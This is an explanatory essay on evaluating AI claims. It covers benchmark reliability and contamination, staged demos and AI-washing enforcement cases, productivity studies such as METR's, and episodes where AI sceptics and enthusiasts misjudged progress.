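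Most benchmarks report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. A company that wants to leave a model working unsupervised also needs to know whether it will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 short questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar ones. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

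The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they would get all 16 answers right for only 86% of the groups. Small differences between models also grew. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers right in a row only 61% of the time if its mistakes fell at random. The best models did better than that because many of their mistakes came from repeatedly getting the same few questions wrong. Users can learn to avoid a task that a model always fails but can't easily plan for random mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from ones it got right only sometimes. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were errors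 in reading pictures.

These results don't show that people are more reliable. The researchers kept questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and dropped those that fewer than three of four people could answer. Even so, people were right only 90.8% of the time on the original questions in the final groups. At that rate, a person who made mistakes at random would get 16 right in a row about 21% of the time. Nobody asked people to repeat the questions, so the real figure for people is unknown.

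Short questions are also a poor test of how well a model does a whole job. Kelly and colleagues asked for single answers and gave the models no tools, such as web search, whereas a real job may take many steps and several tools. An overall score can hide large differences between tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen got all 16 answers right for 93% of the groups on arithmetic and rule-following, but for only 48% of the groups on reading pictures. It might therefore be much more useful for sorting lists than for counting objects in photographs.

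### Remedies and their limits

Keeping the questions secret is the obvious way to prevent contamination. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. But outsiders can't check secret questions for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, which engineers could find only because the problems were public. The risk of undetected faults is greater when a company writes the test for its own product. Ganhotra cites an internal OpenAI benchmark on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%, with no results for other companies' models and no description of how OpenAI had checked the questions. He wants every published score to come with a record of who reviewed the test, what they removed and how they looked for leaks. A benchmark's owner could also let a few outside reviewers see the secret questions.

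Testers should also give each system the same computing resources, because a model often scores higher when it has longer to work. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right for 35% of the groups on a low setting and 68% on a high one. But matching resources is hard. Models work through a problem in units of text called tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 204 per question while Google's Gemini 4 Neon used 9,852. Companies also count tokens differently, and a token may take far more computing in one model than in another. Outsiders can instead compare prices or waiting times, which buyers often care about, though a company can cut its prices without improving its model.

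Error bars show how much a score might change with a different sample of questions or votes. A reader who saw them would know not to make much of a 17-point gap on Chatbot Arena. But they don't account for errors that a test repeats every time, which are a particular problem when an AI model marks the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that, with a single AI judge, three benchmarks could not reach the usual standard of reliability however many questions they had. Extra questions average out the luck of which questions were chosen, but not the judge's biases. On three of the four benchmarks in the study, two judges marking 30 questions were more reliable than one judge marking any number.

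Outside replication can catch invented figures and careless mistakes. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, repeated one of OpenAI's tests and got the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but about 30% of the tasks behind it were broken. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between getting the same result again and reaching the same conclusion with a different experiment. The second kind of replication is harder, but it can reveal a bad test.

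McGreivy and Hakim recommend that journals review a study's plan before the study begins and promise to publish the results whatever they are. This would make it harder for researchers to choose a weak method for comparison afterwards or hide an unfavourable result. It would suit academic studies better than product launches, since companies have little reason to promise to publish bad news.

### Real progress on a flawed test

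A flawed benchmark can still show that systems are improving. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the grading rejects every correct answer to 20 of them. A model that scores 40 has solved half of the 80 fair questions, and a later one that scores 60 has solved three-quarters. Both scores are too low, but the improvement is real. Leaked answers are a worse flaw when measuring improvement, because a newer model may have been trained on more of them and score higher without being any better.

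Improvement on a benchmark may also have little to do with the problem it represents. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) gives the example of programs that sharpen blurry photographs. Researchers often make their test pictures by shrinking sharp ones, then score a program on how well it restores the originals. Real cameras lose detail in other ways, so a program can get better at undoing the shrinking without getting better at sharpening real photographs.

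Readers can check whether progress is real by comparing measures that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Two programming tests taken from the same public websites aren't independent, because one leak could inflate both. Humanity's First Exam is a better check on the coding scores. Google researchers wrote its questions from scratch in 2026, kept most of them secret, and asked mainly about things other than programming. Memorising old software fixes wouldn't help a model with tasks such as counting mugs. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right for 74% of the groups, compared with 50% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, a gap too large to be luck. OpenAI's and Google's newer models also did better than several of their older ones, though some of those gains were small enough to be partly chance.

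Mathematics provides a third measure. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents found a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, confirmed it. A lenient marker or a lucky draw of questions can't explain that result. One proof doesn't show how often the agents fail. But the coding tests, the picture questions and the proof have different weaknesses, so it is unlikely that all three falsely indicate that AI has improved.

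## How can buyers tell whether an AI product works?

Buyers can most reliably tell whether an AI product works by trying it on their own work, without letting the seller choose the cases, and comparing the results with what people achieve without it. Demonstrations are much weaker evidence, because people may secretly be doing the work or the seller may be showing the best of many attempts. Praise from satisfied users is also unreliable, since they can be wrong about how much time a product saves them.

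### People hidden behind the machine

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen, an official at the Habsburg court, unveiled the Mechanical Turk, a figure in Turkish dress that seemed to play chess by clockwork. A strong player hid inside the cabinet on a sliding seat. Before each game the exhibitor opened the doors one after another, and the player slid away from whichever part the audience could see. The Turk toured for decades. Spectators could see that it played well, but they couldn't tell from its play who was choosing the moves.

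American prosecutors say that a shopping app called Nate worked on the same principle. Nate promised to use AI to complete a purchase on any shopping website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million, according to *Complaint* (2025), a civil lawsuit by the US investment regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked him how often a person had to step in. Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that contract workers were placing virtually every order by hand at the time. In June 2021 a Nate employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

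*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre. It alleges that the CEO, Saniger, restricted access to the screen showing the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret. He has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test* (2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls his case the first over false AI claims to head for trial rather than settle.

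The fund's employee tested the app by buying something with it, and the purchase went through. This didn't show that the app worked automatically, because a customer receives the same product whether a person or a program orders it. The SEC also alleges that engineers stood by to rescue demonstrations, and that Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of investors whose later orders they should complete quickly. A tougher test would have been to place 200 orders at once from accounts that Nate couldn't connect with an investor. Saniger had told another fund that an order took ten seconds on average, but if a person needs three minutes per order, 20 workers would take half an hour to complete all 200.

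Saniger's answer also contained a warning. The investor had asked about the failure rate "today", but the range of 93% to 97% assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world", so it was not a count of the orders Nate was handling.

Using people isn't deceptive if the seller admits it. Many companies reasonably have staff check difficult cases. But a buyer needs to know how many cases staff check, because a service that depends on them costs more to expand and may let strangers see private data.

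### What happened at Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps, filed for bankruptcy in June 2025. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reports that the company told lenders to expect $220 million in sales for 2024 but made about $50 million. One lender seized $37 million, leaving the company with $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Builder.ai and the Indian company VerSe had also billed each other roughly equal amounts for years. Sources in Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) called this a way to inflate sales, which VerSe's co-founder denied.

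The most famous claim about Builder.ai, that 700 engineers in India pretended to be its AI, Natasha, is probably false. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* draws on interviews with former employees, who described a real code generator that about 15 engineers had built on top of language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Builder.ai also used between 500 and 1,000 outside programmers to build apps for clients, and had openly advertised a "network of geeks" in 2021. The Financial Times traced the rumour to a post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast. The Pragmatic Engineer had itself repeated the rumour a week before its article correcting it.

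TechSpot, citing documents and interviews reviewed by Bloomberg, reports instead that engineers in India wrote clients' code by hand and were told to imitate an AI's replies. One former engineer recalled being told never to mention where they were or use Indian English phrases. That instruction is equally consistent with an outsourcing firm hiding its location and with people posing as a machine. By 2024, having people imitate a code generator would also have been slower and more expensive than using one.

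The company may still have exaggerated how much its AI did. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that people were doing most of the work that the company, then called Engineer.ai, attributed to AI. Whether a company's product works is a separate question from whether its sales figures are true.

### Staged, edited and selected demonstrations

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself from a house to the company's offices in California. A caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Ashok Elluswamy, a senior Tesla engineer, testified about the video in 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said the team had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, drivers had taken control during practice runs, and a test car had hit a fence while trying to park. He said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what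 customers could buy at the time.

The truck maker Nikola released a promotional video in which a prototype seemed to be driving along a road. The SEC found that the truck was rolling downhill, according to Quinn Emanuel. Nikola paid a $125 million penalty over this and other misleading statements, without admitting or denying the findings.

Even a video with no tricks in it can mislead if the seller chose it from many. If a robot folds a shirt successfully on 30% of its attempts and its makers film ten attempts, there is a 97% chance that they will have at least one success to publish.

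In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with an edited video in which someone talked and moved objects around on a table while Gemini seemed to watch and answer aloud. Google's staff had actually given the model still pictures and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini seemed to recognise the game rock, paper, scissors from silent hand gestures. A post for programmers on Google's blog showed that the staff had supplied pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that it was a game. Google disclosed in the video's description that it had shortened the answers and cut the delays, but it didn't mention the hint there. It later released versions of Gemini that do discuss live video, so its claim was premature.

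Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, reports that the American advertising industry's own watchdog keeps finding companies that advertise unreleased AI features or use demonstrations that imply better performance than their products can consistently deliver.

Buyers can avoid most of this by picking the test cases themselves, at random, from their own recent work. They also need plenty of cases, because a product that fails one time in ten will still get through 20 without a mistake about 12% of the time.

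### Watson for Oncology

Sometimes the demonstration is fair but the seller offers the product for a different job. IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, which was a real achievement. IBM then promoted Watson as an adviser to cancer doctors. A quiz question has one known answer, usually found in a text, whereas choosing a patient's treatment means working from untidy medical records, and sometimes nobody knows which treatment is right.

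The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on an advisory system based on IBM's Watson and shelved it in 2016 without using it to treat patients. University auditors criticised how the centre had managed the contracts but gave no opinion on whether the technology worked.

IBM had developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents in which the company's specialists and customers had identified "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one test, the program suggested treating an invented patient who was already bleeding badly with a drug that can cause severe bleeding. Its trainers had mostly used invented patients, including 635 with lung cancer and only 106 with ovarian cancer, and a few New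 York specialists had chosen the treatments. STAT found no evidence that the program had harmed a real patient.

Hospitals published studies of the product, but these mainly measured how often it agreed with local doctors. It agreed in 93% of breast cancer cases at a hospital in India and 49% of colon cancer cases at one in South Korea. If it always agreed with the doctors, they would have no reason to buy it, and when it disagreed, a study of agreement couldn't show who was right. Neither figure shows whether patients would do better with the program. Testing that would have required a trial comparing patients whose doctors used it with patients whose doctors didn't. IBM eventually dropped the product, and in 2022 it agreed to sell much of its health business to an investment firm.

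### Penalties for AI-washing

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers that had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the charges. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also describes the case of Kubient, which sold software for detecting fake views of online advertisements. Kubient claimed in its offer to investors that the software had prevented about 300% more fraud than rival products, but the SEC alleged that the software had analysed no actual data. Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

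Several of the 2026 cases involve investment schemes. In May the SEC (2026) accused a Texan of raising about $12.3 million from some 150 people, partly by promising to trade cryptocurrency with his own AI. In August it settled with GenesisAI, a start-up that had planned a marketplace for AI models. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors while forecasting up to $250 million in revenue and claiming a customer waiting list that didn't exist. Romero's *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (2026) describes a newer lawsuit over a supposed AI trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), the SEC's head of enforcement told Reuters in October that the agency was examining what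 AI companies disclose to investors.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive claims made to businesses as well as consumers, and Fleischaker notes that many of its recent cases concern claims to businesses. One involved Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC said that Workado had trained the program almost entirely on academic writing and that it did poorly on anything else. Workado must now have reliable evidence for any claim about accuracy. Everything-PR reports that the FTC's settlement with Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts.

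Krawiec reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose software writes text. The case was mainly about customers using the software to write fake reviews, not about whether it worked, so the decision doesn't suggest that the FTC has become more tolerant of false advertising.

These cases rarely get buyers much money back. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about earnings and refunds, and in March 2026 the company accepted an $18 million judgment. It couldn't pay, so its operators have to hand over only $50,000. GenesisAI's founder owes about $109,000, or 2% of what investors put in. Regulators can also take years to act, so the absence of a case against a company is not evidence that its product works.

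### Do users know whether they are faster?

Many people who buy AI tools sincerely report that the tools save them time. In 2025 METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested such reports in an experiment with 16 experienced programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR asked the programmers to list real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks.

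Defining the tasks in advance was important. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can raise both without more work getting done if programmers write longer code or split one change into several.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

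The plausible range was wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers also knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and fewer than half had used Cursor, the main AI tool, before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later systems speeding up the same people.

The slowdown probably no longer applies. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. Those ten now took about 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers about 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR (2026) said these figures probably understated the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take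 two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but couldn't tell by how much.

In a survey that METR published in May, people typically reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first experiment had been (METR, 2026). Some people may really work three times as fast, but a manager shouldn't budget for that gain based on a survey.

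### More code, but not many more products

A company can also measure the wrong output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each one submitted doubled, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra code wasn't obviously bad. But the firm had told staff to raise the number of changes, and that number doesn't show whether customers gained anything.

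MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a finding by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Leon Yang that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

One possible reason is that writing code is only part of the job. Suppose it takes 35 of the 100 days needed to release a program, and planning, reviewing and testing take the rest. A 180% increase means programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, so the 35 days shrink to 12.5. Each release then takes 77.5 days, and the company can release only 29% more programs. The real figures may have other causes, such as programmers using AI for small improvements that nobody would have paid for before. A 30% increase in releases is still a large benefit, but a buyer who expected 180% would have paid too much.

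The same calculation applies outside software. Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to summarise a contract. If a program writes the summary instantly, but the clerk spends four minutes checking each one and has to redo one in five from scratch, the average is six minutes, a saving of 40%. If checking takes eight minutes because the clerk has to read most of the contract, the average is ten minutes and the program saves no time.

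### Questions to ask before buying

Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor, suggests asking whether a product works as claimed and whether it could cause harm even if it does. Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* reports his example of programs that supposedly catch students cheating with AI. These programs often accuse the wrong students, especially those whose first language isn't English. Face recognition can cause harm because it works well enough to be used for mass surveillance.

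Narayanan also criticised programs that predict which defendants are safe to release before trial. He said they were right less than 70% of the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin. A coin may be the wrong comparison, because the base rate matters here too. If 70% of released defendants return to court, predicting that everyone will return is right more often than such a program. The courts would also need to know how often judges are right without the program.

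A University of Michigan guide for public bodies gives more detailed questions. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, relies on Gartner's hype cycle to argue that AI is near a peak of excessive expectations, which is weak support, but the questions are useful whatever stage AI has reached. Combined with Narayanan's and with the cases above, they suggest asking a seller:

- What can the product do today, and which features are still planned?
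- How often do your staff step in, and may we see the records?
- Who outside your company has tested it, on what cases, and what did they compare it with?
- What data did you train it on, and how closely does that data resemble ours?
- Which similar customers have stopped using it, and may we speak to them?
- What will it cost in total, including the time our staff spend checking its work?
- Could we get the same result with ordinary software or a simpler procedure?
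- What happens when it makes a mistake, who will notice, and who could get hurt?

Answers to these questions are only claims, so the buyer should also ask for a trial. An insurer, for example, could take 200 recent claims, assign half at random to staff with the product and half to staff without it, and decide beforehand to measure the total time and the number of errors. The people checking for errors should not know which claims involved the product. The insurer should repeat the trial after a major update, since a product that failed last year may work now. If the seller is confident of a particular figure, the insurer can put it in the contract, with the right to cancel if the product falls short.

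## When were the sceptics wrong?

Sceptics have most often been wrong when they assumed that all future systems would share the limits of existing ones, or kept to a conclusion despite good new evidence against it. Dismissing a technology that works can do as much harm as believing in one that doesn't. In 2006, most specialists in computer vision had a low opinion of neural networks, and a student who trusted their judgement would have spent years on methods that neural networks were about to overtake. Trusting an enthusiast could also be a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better within five years, and a medical student who believed him would have given up a career that is still in demand.

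### Hubert Dreyfus and the chess program

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at MIT, which had one of the world's leading AI laboratories. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers with alchemists, whose early successes convinced them that they would eventually turn lead into gold. He noticed that AI researchers kept solving the easy part of a problem quickly, announcing that the rest would soon follow, and then getting stuck. He thought calling this progress was like climbing a tree and claiming to be on the way to the moon.

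Dreyfus also checked other people's claims. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for its proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, saying that the greatest mathematicians had missed the proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus of Alexandria had given the same proof in about AD 300.

Dreyfus attributed the failures to differences between how people think and how computers work. A good chess player notices that a rook is undefended because vague cues from the whole board draw attention to it, whereas the programs of the time had to search through possible moves. In everyday life, he argued, endlessly many facts might matter. Someone betting on a horse may need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A computer would have to either check every such fact, which would take for ever, or ignore some that turned out to be decisive. He concluded that the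 boundary of what digital computers could do "is near", and that they could not translate ordinary language or recognise varied and distorted patterns.

Dreyfus was right about the methods of his day. Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts failed, and the makers of expert systems later found out how hard it is to write human knowledge down as rules. But he also concluded that no digital computer could do what the early programs couldn't. Digital computers now translate languages and recognise faces by combining many weak cues that no programmer has listed, which is close to how he thought people do it.

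Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Seymour Papert arranged for him to play one written by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that this didn't rescue the argument. If Greenblatt's program was not a significant advance, Papert argued, then the "near" boundary lay beyond the chess that most people can play, and researchers were not deluded to aim for ordinary human ability. If it was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed. Dreyfus's sentence may well have been true when he wrote it, but in the same paper he had argued that the limits of such programs would prove to be "a matter of principle".

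Papert found other weaknesses. Dreyfus relied on old evidence, such as a 1960 game in which a ten-year-old beat a program its makers hadn't finished debugging. He also held computers to a standard that people don't meet, since human gamblers overlook quarrels between jockeys too. And he never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

Papert estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. Looking four moves further ahead multiplies the work by 30⁴, or 810,000, so a computer a million times as fast gains only about four moves if it examines every move. Dreyfus was right to take this growth seriously. But four moves make a big difference in chess, and programs gain more by skipping lines of play that can't affect the result. By 1997 Deep Blue was examining about 200 million positions a second.

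Papert complained that whenever one method failed, Dreyfus decided the problem was unsolvable. The next year Papert and Minsky published their own mistaken guess, that neural networks with more layers would be "sterile".

### Two tests that should have changed minds

Many researchers still thought poorly of neural networks in 2012. That year the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, one of the main developers of neural networks, on the grounds that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system. Most specialists thought that such systems had to be designed by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task.

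Later that year Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as an error if the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that their network had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry.

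This was strong evidence. The organisers kept the answers to the test photographs secret. The losing programs were the best that rival teams could build, so the win wasn't due to a weak baseline. With 100,000 or more test photographs, luck could explain only a fraction of a percentage point of the difference. The winning team also made its software public.

The doubters had based their conclusion on networks trained with too little data and too little computing power. Earlier image collections typically held tens of thousands of labelled pictures, whereas this network learned from 1.2 million. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The team predicted that faster cards and bigger collections would improve the results, and by 2015 the winning error rate was below 4%. It was no longer reasonable to say that a vision system had to be designed by hand, though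 a sceptic could still reasonably say that labelling photographs is a long way from understanding them.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, passed an even better test in 2020. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found, or are about to find, but haven't published, so a program can't have memorised the answers. Teams usually have three weeks to send in predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory results.

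CASP scores each prediction out of 100 for how closely it matches the structure determined in the laboratory. Above 90, the differences are about the size of ordinary laboratory errors. In 2018 the best predictions for the hardest proteins scored a little over 60. In 2020 they scored about 85, and AlphaFold scored above 90 on about two-thirds of all targets. Other teams did better on only four of the 96 targets. For one protein, the best predictions fitted the laboratory's measurements better than the laboratory's structure did.

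The organisers had also thought that learning from data alone could never reach such accuracy, so in 2008 they added a category for refining predictions with simulated physics. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that this assumption now looks incorrect. CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020) describes the problem as largely solved for single proteins. However, most proteins work in groups, and predictions of how they fit together had improved only a little since 2018.

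### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Gary Marcus, an American psychologist, is one of the best-known critics of neural networks. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) opens with Hinton's advice about radiologists. Marcus was right that the forecast behind that advice had failed.

Marcus's main target was scaling. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had found that language models improve in a regular way as developers give them more data, more computing power and larger networks. In Fortune (2025), Marcus recalls objecting that the wrong measures had improved. His criticism was fair, because the OpenAI paper measured how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a model can get better at that without getting equally better at reasoning.

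The title of Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", suggested that progress was about to stall, but it didn't. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later, and by 2026 language models were helping to prove famous theorems. Marcus assessed the essay himself in early 2025. He conceded that he hadn't foreseen how well a product such as Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work, but called most of the rest "bang on".

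In a later post, Marcus described the essay's claim more narrowly. He wrote that it had argued that scaling language models would not by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and that developers would have to add symbolic tools. The essay, he said, had never been about AI's upper limits. He made the same point in an interview with Communications of the ACM. This looks like a retreat from the title's bold claim to one that is easier to defend, but the original essay did argue for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. Developers have since moved in that direction, with models that run programs, search the web and use proof assistants.

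The narrower claim is hard to test, though, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and hardly any leading model still relies on scaling alone. Marcus can attribute any failure to the limits of scaling and any success that involved tools to the tools. To make the claim testable, he would have to say in advance which result would count against it.

Gary Marcus reports that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 came true, but he scored them himself, and it is usually safe to predict that AGI won't arrive next year. His bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, is a better test because an opponent agreed to the terms. The bet is about which of ten difficult tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

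### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Apple researchers published "The Illusion of Thinking", a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models increasingly hard puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. Many commentators took this as proof that AI can't reason.

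Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, soon pointed out two flaws. One of the other puzzles, ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team still marked the models wrong for not finding one.

Lawsen also objected that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs. Thirteen discs need 8,191 moves, or roughly 82,000 tokens at about ten tokens a move, which is more than the 64,000 that the models could produce. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, several models wrote a correct one.

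Longer answers are also more likely to contain a mistake. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle, would complete the 255 moves for eight discs about 77% of the time, the 1,023 moves for ten discs 36% of the time, and the 4,095 moves for twelve discs less than 2% of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse in reasoning, although the model is no worse at choosing each move.

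These objections don't refute the whole study. Some models failed at ten discs or fewer, well within the length limit, and did no better when the researchers told them the method. They also failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The Apple team had good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at following a long procedure, which is a useful warning. But this doesn't show that the models couldn't reason, because a person who can reason may also lose track after several hundred moves.

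### Did 95% of AI pilots fail?

In the summer of 2025 a group at MIT called Project NANDA reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Headlines turned this into "95% of AI pilots are failing". The group had looked at about 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers at conferences. The famous figure came from one row of a chart:

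| Type of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Successfully put it into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes organisations that never tried a task-specific tool. A quarter of the organisations that piloted one succeeded, as did four in five of those that piloted a general language model, so neither figure supports the headline.

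The definition of success was also strict. A task-specific tool counted only if users or executives said it had made a marked or lasting difference to productivity or profit, so one that saved a little time was a failure. The group warned that its figures came from interviews and were only roughly accurate. If they are based on the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them. The report also didn't compare AI projects with ordinary software projects, many of which fail too.

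Project NANDA was developing technology for AI agents, and its report recommended tools that remember and learn, as agents are meant to do. Readers who would have noticed this interest if the statistic had been favourable to AI often missed it. The report's finding that companies struggle to fit specialised AI tools into their work was still believable, but the report was weak evidence about how well the technology works.

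People who answer the sceptics can be careless too. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* makes several good points against dismissing AI, but one of its examples is the claim that AI helped scientists discover 44% more materials. That figure came from Toner-Rodgers's paper, which MIT disowned a few months later.

### From Erdős to Riemann

Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, runs a website that tracks the more than a thousand problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that this was a serious misrepresentation, and Weil deleted his post. When Bloom's site listed a problem as "open", it meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers.

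The claim deserved rejection because there was a simpler explanation, that GPT-5 had found all its solutions in existing papers, and anyone could confirm this by reading them. Dreyfus had debunked the geometry program's "new" proof in the same way 60 years earlier. GPT-5's search was still useful, since old solutions can be hard to find when they are in obscure journals or use different terms.

Sceptics would have been wrong to conclude that AI could only find other people's proofs. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved one of Erdős's problems more or less on its own, with no earlier solution that anyone could find. In September OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, the company had written the whole result in the proof assistant Lean.

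On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several different checking programs had accepted every step.

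Past experience gave people good reason to doubt the announcement. When a mathematician claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2008, four years after another failed attempt, Elwes (2008), in *Riemann Hypothesis*, advised readers to bet against it, and he was right. Mentioning Lean was not enough to remove the doubt. In April 2025, Logan (2025) had offered Lean's online community an amateur project on the hypothesis that he said compiled without gaps, but the problem remained open.

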